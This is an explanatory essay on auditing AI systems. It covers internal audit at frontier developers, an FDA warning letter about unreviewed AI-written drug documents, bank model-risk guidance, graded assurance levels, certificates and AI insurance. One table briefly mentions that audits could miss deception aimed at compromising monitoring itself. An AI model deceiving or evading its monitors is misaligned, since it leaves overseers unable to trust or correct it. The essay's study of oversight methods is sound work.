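The internal controls that the Illinois auditor must assess are steps meant to prevent a failure or catch it in time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the methods of corporate internal auditors to AI developers. An auditor first asks whether a control would work if everyone followed it (design effectiveness), then whether people follow it and whether it works in practice (operating effectiveness).

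The answers depend on different kinds of information. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four: structural (such as policies and board minutes), procedural (how staff are supposed to carry out the policies), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs, test results and model weights). An auditor with only the first two can judge the design of a control but not whether it operates. Some of their examples translate easily to the lender:

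| Evidence | Control test at an AI developer | Equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find cases where it stopped or changed a release | Find cases where the lending policy stopped a change to the scoring model |
| Board minutes | Check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Check whether the lender launched the agent over staff objections |
| Model weights | Verify that the released version is the one that passed the safety tests | Verify that customers get scores from the version the lender tested for bias |
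| Reports of attempts to break the model | Check that repairs address the cause of a failure and not just the prompts that exposed it | Check that the lender fixed the cause of mixed-up credit reports, not just the files in the complaint |
| Incident reports | Verify that incidents led to updates or better controls | Verify that successful appeals led to changes in the agent's instructions |

Checking whether a developer's framework has ever changed a decision is particularly useful, because a rule that has never changed anything may be too weak to matter. But a framework may also have never stopped a release because the developer's models were all safe, so an auditor would need to look at borderline cases before criticising it.

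One example is the rule that an employee must approve every refusal of a loan above £20,000. The auditor assesses the rule's design by checking whether the software can send a refusal without an approval. She assesses its operation by drawing a random sample of refusals and checking that someone with the right authority approved each one before the letter went out. Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the employees had read the files. If they approved all 5,000 refusals last year, the agent may have been very accurate or the employees may have clicked "approve" without looking.

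An auditor can check whether a lender's employees catch mistakes by adding 20 test files with known errors, such as a credit report for someone else with the same name. If the employees approve 14 of the 20, the control operates on schedule but doesn't work. This is an input-output test of people, so an auditor can test procedures without relying on documents. She needs the lender's cooperation to keep the test secret from the staff and to stop letters about these files from going out.

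Gomez and colleagues also give an invented audit finding that would matter at the lender. In it, a developer's routine deletion schedule removed key data from its logs of conversations involved in incidents before investigators could read it. Someone who checked only that the company had a logging policy and followed it would have found nothing wrong.

Timing is another difficulty. Major developers release a model about every 110 days, according to figures the paper cites, so each would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit stable matters, such as who can approve a release, while matters that change faster need more frequent checks or continuous monitoring. Audits of model behaviour go out of date fastest and cost the most, which may help explain why legislators find it easier to require audits of governance.

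### A drug manufacturer's missing validation

Regulators can require evidence about both process and output, as they do for medicines. American drug manufacturers must test their products and validate the manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably produces what it should. Testing a sample isn't enough. If contamination occurs at random and 20 bottles from a batch test clean, as many as 14% of the bottles could still be contaminated. The same calculation limits what an auditor can learn from loan files.

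*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent to a manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, on 2 April. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the facility. The company had released products without testing each batch for microbes, and had relied on suppliers' certificates about its ingredients without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

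Purolea used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and the FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents. The company had also distributed its drugs without validating its production process. It told inspectors that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA answered that if the company resumed production and used AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear whatever the AI produced.

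The process that Purolea failed to validate was drug manufacturing, not the AI agent's reasoning, so the letter doesn't set a rule for auditing how AI systems reach decisions. It does establish that a company can't pass its own duties on to an agent. If the lender relied on a model supplier's published test results without checking them, it would be making the same kind of mistake that Purolea made with its certificates.

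### Whether procedural audits reward paperwork

Purolea's case also strengthens an old objection to procedural audits. A company can have excellent documents and poor practice, and an auditor who reads only the documents will approve it. Writing those documents used to take enough work to be some evidence of effort, but an AI agent can now write a complete set of procedures in minutes for a company whose staff have never read them.

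Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them. An audit of its governance could have found everything in order.

Supporters of procedural audits can reply that this objection applies only to poor ones. An auditor of Equifax could have taken a list of known weaknesses and checked whether the company had fixed each one. Gomez and colleagues also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. A writing tool can produce a policy much more easily than it can produce evidence of what people did, such as timestamps, samples of completed work and planted errors.

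This reply seems right, but it doesn't help when everyone follows a procedure that doesn't work, such as a safety test that is too easy. Auditors can discover this only by examining the tests or running better ones. Procedural audits can also catch problems that tests of the model would miss. If a safety committee approves releases without reading the test results, an auditor can report it before the developer builds a dangerous model, even if tests of the current model would find no problem.

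Whether an audit examines more than paperwork depends on what the law lets auditors see and requires them to do. The Illinois act requires developers to write and implement a framework, and it requires auditors to disclose what kind of information they reviewed. Readers can then tell whether an auditor interviewed staff and sampled decisions or only read policies, though either report would satisfy the act.

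### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would make this difference explicit. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves, based on how long the auditor spends, what she can see and how far she relies on what the company tells her:

| Level | Time and main access | Work that goes beyond the previous level | What the audit could still miss |
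|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with the option to switch off safety filters; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; systems the company didn't disclose |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the model in use is the one audited | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
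| AAL-3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data and all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and access to facilities at short notice | Checking computer chips for tampering; several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways to cheat |

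An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that she had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

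The scale is meant to keep an auditor from drawing the wrong conclusion about a whole company from an accurate finding about one part of it. She might approve a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards. She might also test a model the week before the company relaxes its filters. Higher levels reduce these risks because the auditor sees more of the company for longer.

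An Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. An auditor could examine a developer's governance as thoroughly as AAL-2 requires without ever querying a model, though even AAL-1 includes such queries. A single grade would hide that gap, so she should report her evidence about the model and the organisation separately.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that an auditor has to account for how a company used its chips in order to confirm that it has no undisclosed models, and reliable methods for this are still in development. Another is that the auditor needs to examine every model closely without creating a new way for someone to steal it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on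 small models that weren't in commercial use.

The institutions are also missing. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably also need government involvement, since Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

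## What businesses, banks and insurers ask for

Companies often pay for AI audits that no law requires. A lender, for example, has to choose a supplier for its AI agent and bears the cost of the agent's mistakes. When something goes wrong, it needs to find the cause, and it may have to defend a decision to a customer or a court.

| The lender wants to | Input-output evidence | Process evidence |
|---|---|---|
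| Choose a supplier | Each agent's results on the same past files | How the supplier tests updates and warns customers about them |
| Prevent costly errors | Error rates on ordinary and difficult files | Whether staff catch mistakes before letters go out |
| Find a fault | Which inputs trigger it | The step at which it entered, from the agent's trace |
| Defend a decision | What would have happened with a different postcode | What the agent did in this case, and how the lender had checked it beforehand |

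When a lender is choosing between good suppliers, their test results can be too close to show which is better. Suppose two agents handle 500 files whose correct decisions the lender knows. Agent A gets 470 right and agent B gets 460. If only A is right on 25 files and only B is right on 15, McNemar's test gives z = 10 / √40, or about 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The lender might then reasonably prefer the supplier with better logs.

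A Canadian case shows what evidence a company may need in court. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Records of careful testing might have supported a claim of reasonable care.

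### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

Banks have had to think about this for longer than most businesses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it through the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same main elements for checking a model.

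The first is conceptual soundness. Reviewers assess the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the tests its developers ran. This is process evidence, but it needn't include a full theory of how the model works. According to the guidance, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what actually happened. The third is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs well as customers, products and markets change.

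Suppose the lender's model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default:

| Borrowers | Number | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200 | 8 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 32 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 41 |

The total looks excellent, but the model badly underestimated the risk for self-employed borrowers. If their true risk had been 4%, the lender would have expected 8 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so 19 is roughly four standard deviations too high. This assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession. The lender would have had to wait a year or more for these figures. A reviewer of the model's design could have noticed before the first loan that the training data contained few self-employed people.

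Outcomes analysis also differs from the paired tests an auditor uses to look for discrimination. It shows whether a model's predictions came true for people who got loans, but a model can predict defaults accurately even if its scores depend on postcode.

The guidance has large gaps. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it might not cover the lender's refusal of everyone earning less than £25,000, even if that rule turned away more people than the scoring model did. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the guidance doesn't cover the lender's agent. On the same day, the OCC (2026) rescinded 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models,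 and the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap for agents with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This seems right, and it would put the lender's agent in a high tier because the agent refuses people credit.

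Examiners can also look for evidence that controls keep working, including tests, documentation, checks on suppliers and internal audits. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework sets no requirements for banks. A bank can learn from it what an examiner might ask, but not how much evidence would be enough. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September.

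### Suppliers who will not show their models

Most banks buy at least some of their models. The Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data or method, but says the principles still apply. The bank should understand the supplier's design and development data, and keep checking the model's results against actual outcomes. The 2011 guidance was more specific about what to do without the code. Banks were to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs to see how the output moves, and on comparisons with other models.

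When process evidence is missing, bank supervisors have long accepted outside tests as a partial substitute. A lender can compare a bought model's predictions with its own borrowers' defaults, and can monitor the model for as long as it likes, but it would still have to take the supplier's word about how many self-employed people were in the training data. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, complains that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems they didn't design and can't see into. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports a similar complaint from regulators about core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account software. Regulators say these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' checks.

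Banks want clearer rules more than stricter ones. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, told the White House in October 2025 that guidance on models and suppliers should apply to AI. It also said that supervisors interpreted this guidance inconsistently, and called that a barrier (CBA, 2025).

In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing their guidance on suppliers too. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says a bank could decide that other factors make up for a supplier's inability to share information. The bank would still be liable for what the supplier did on its behalf. The new guidance would be non-binding, and the agencies are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

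Whether this is sensible depends on which factors a bank counts. If the lender can't learn how a supplier tested its agent, it could make up for much of the missing evidence by having a loan officer compare every refusal with the original documents. A supplier's good reputation would help very little, because it isn't evidence of how the agent handles this lender's files.

In August 2026 the FDIC described a possible standards body that would certify banks' suppliers and reduce this work. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026) sets out the plan, under which suppliers would prepare one standard package of evidence and face fewer repeated requests from banks. Clark Hill, a law firm, expects small banks to benefit most. If 200 banks each spend 30 hours assessing the same supplier, they spend 6,000 hours in total. A single assessment could take 300 hours and be ten times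 as thorough as each bank's. But all 200 banks would then miss whatever that assessment missed. It also couldn't cover the instructions each bank gives its own agent, and adding such context was enough to produce racial gaps in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

### Testing inside an application

A buyer who can't inspect the model can often inspect the application built around it. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tried this in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations included the bank Standard Chartered and Changi General Hospital.

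One of the pilot organisers' main recommendations was to test intermediate points in an application's pipeline as well as its final output. They thought this would help with debugging and increase confidence in the results. They also advised companies to work out which risks mattered in their own setting before designing tests, to expect to create much of the test data themselves, and to be careful when using language models as judges.

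The advice about pipelines is easy to apply to the lender. Suppose its agent extracts an applicant's income from payslips, calculates the ratio of debt to income, and then decides. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, 0.97³, or about 91%, of files get through without an error. Someone who checks only the decisions will see some of the other 9% go wrong but won't know which step to repair, and will miss files where the agent misread the income but still reached the right decision. Checking the extracted income against the payslips would expose both kinds of error without any access to the language model.

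The pilot is good evidence that this kind of testing is practical in working businesses. It is weaker evidence about how much the tests achieved, because the testing firms sell such services and the organisations volunteered to take part.

### Interviewing the people around a system

Looking inside the pipeline still leaves out the people who design and use it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built at Carnegie Mellon University that covers both an organisation's process and the outcomes. They call this assurance and reserve "audit" for checks that focus on outcomes and usually come after release, though many other writers use "audit" for both.

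An assessor starts with a matrix of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether a system is worth building to monitoring it in use. She then interviews each group, including managers, developers, end-users and the communities affected. She grades both the process and the results against a second matrix, which describes good practice at each stage. Her report ends with recommendations for improvement.

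Interviews can reveal faults that neither tests nor documents would explain. Suppose tests show that the lender's model scores people with irregular income badly, and the developers produce a memo warning staff about this. If the loan officers say they have never seen the memo, the assessor knows rewriting it won't help.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool for tagging business documents at a large company and on a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. But they applied it themselves, and without a comparison group they can't tell whether a cheaper audit would have found the same problems. They also don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes. They treat process and outcomes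 as complementary and incomplete signals. That is a good reason to collect evidence on both, but it gives little help to a buyer who can afford only one.

### What a certificate covers

Many buyers ask for a certificate instead of arranging an audit of their own. The best-known ones examine quite different things:

| Scheme | What the examiner checks | What could still be wrong at the lender |
|---|---|---|
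| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | The agent's decisions are inaccurate or biased |
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | The data is secure but the model reasons badly about it |
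| AIUC-1 certificate | Policies and technical safeguards for AI agents, with regular outside tests of the agent | The agent behaves differently with the lender's instructions and files |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an organisation decides which of 38 listed controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out. A certifier reviews the documents, checks that people follow them, and returns each year to check again. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model. A certificate can cover only part of a company, so a buyer should check that it covers the product she wants.

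An accountant issues a SOC 2 report under criteria set by the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually several months. Type 2 is much better evidence that, for instance, the supplier removed former employees' access to customers' files. A buyer who asks only whether a supplier "has SOC 2" won't see the exceptions the accountant listed in the report. Neither type requires the accountant to ask the model any questions.

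AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure AI agents. It requires outside tests at least every three months, for problems such as vulnerability to attack and made-up answers, as well as controls such as logging. An insurer has reason to want tests because it has to estimate how often an agent will fail and what that will cost. But the company also profits if its standard becomes popular, so its account of the standard's value is not independent evidence.

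### What an insurer needs to know

Insurers can also write a performance level into the policy. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the startup Armilla, for legal claims over an AI tool's mistakes. It pays only if the tool has performed worse than the insurer initially expected. For example, a chatbot's accuracy might fall from 95% to 85%. The 95% has to come from tests run before the policy starts. To prove the 85%, the policyholder needs records of real answers. If 170 of 200 randomly chosen answers were right, the estimate is 85% with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is enough to show a drop from 95%. Without the records, the policyholder could only run new tests on a system that might have changed since the loss.

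Test results are less useful for judging the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. Imagine an insurer that covers 50 lenders using AI agents, each with a 2% chance per year of a £5 million loss. It would pay out £5 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is below one in a million. But if all 50 agents run on the same language model and a faulty update would affect every one of them, there could be a 2% chance of losing £250 million. Each lender's test results would look the same in both cases. The insurer has to ask which model each agent uses, who can update it and whether the lender can go back to the previous version.

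Some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, from a report by Gallagher Re and MIT. The starting number was probably small, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker and benefits when companies worry about gaps in their cover.

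### What buyers and auditors are given

Auditors don't always get the evidence they ask for. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance firms said a lack of information about AI systems was a barrier to their work. Their clients may refuse to share it because they want to protect commercial secrets, have other priorities or don't recognise the risks. Some may fear giving away too much because nobody has told them what an auditor needs. These firms have an interest in wider access, but Lara Groves and colleagues heard similar complaints in interviews about New York's hiring law.

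Buyers don't always ask for evidence. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees in seven American cities and found that AI often reached their departments without going through the usual purchasing process. When that happens, there may be no stage at which anyone asks for test results or documents.

Auditors have plenty of software for running tests. Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and compared their needs with 390 available tools. Many of the tools helped set standards or evaluate systems, but they often gave little help with holding anyone accountable. An auditor may therefore find it easier to produce test scores than to find out whom a system has harmed, whatever the client needs.

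The quality of what buyers pay for is also uncertain. Britain's AI assurance market had about 524 firms and was worth roughly £1 billion in 2024. The UK government found that no certification came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The government is promoting the industry, which makes these admissions somewhat more credible but calls for more caution about its forecast that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035.

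### Cost, secrets and speed

Some of the reluctance to share evidence is reasonable. A £300,000 audit adds £3 per application for a lender that handles 100,000 applications a year, but £300 for one that handles 1,000. Certification can also be slow. The British roadmap mentions a cybersecurity scheme whose approvals took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Major developers release models so often that a certificate that slow could describe a model one to three versions old when it arrived.

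The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal work but not replace it, because the developer's staff know the system best. Outsiders can confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power, and might be impossible where a test relies on confidential techniques or on infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. Few organisations can do this work well, and different assessors' results are hard to compare because there are no technical standards.

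These drawbacks are real, but the Frontier Model Forum also gives a good reason not to rely on documents alone. It notes that repeating tests often reveals errors in how the developer ran them, which reviewers can't catch by reading only the methodology.

It also suggests that limited checks may be enough for models far from dangerous capabilities. This would save money, but the developer's own tests usually determine which models qualify. If those tests are too weak, a model will seem safer than it is and get less of the outside scrutiny that might have exposed the mistake. An assessor could reduce this problem cheaply by repeating a few randomly chosen tests on every model, including those the developer considers harmless.

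Suppliers have a weaker case for withholding evidence as a trade secret when a business buyer asks for it. A lender, for example, mostly needs a record of what the agent did with its applicants' files, advance notice of updates and the chance to rerun its tests before an update takes effect. The supplier can provide all of these without revealing the model's weights or training methods, which the lender rarely needs.
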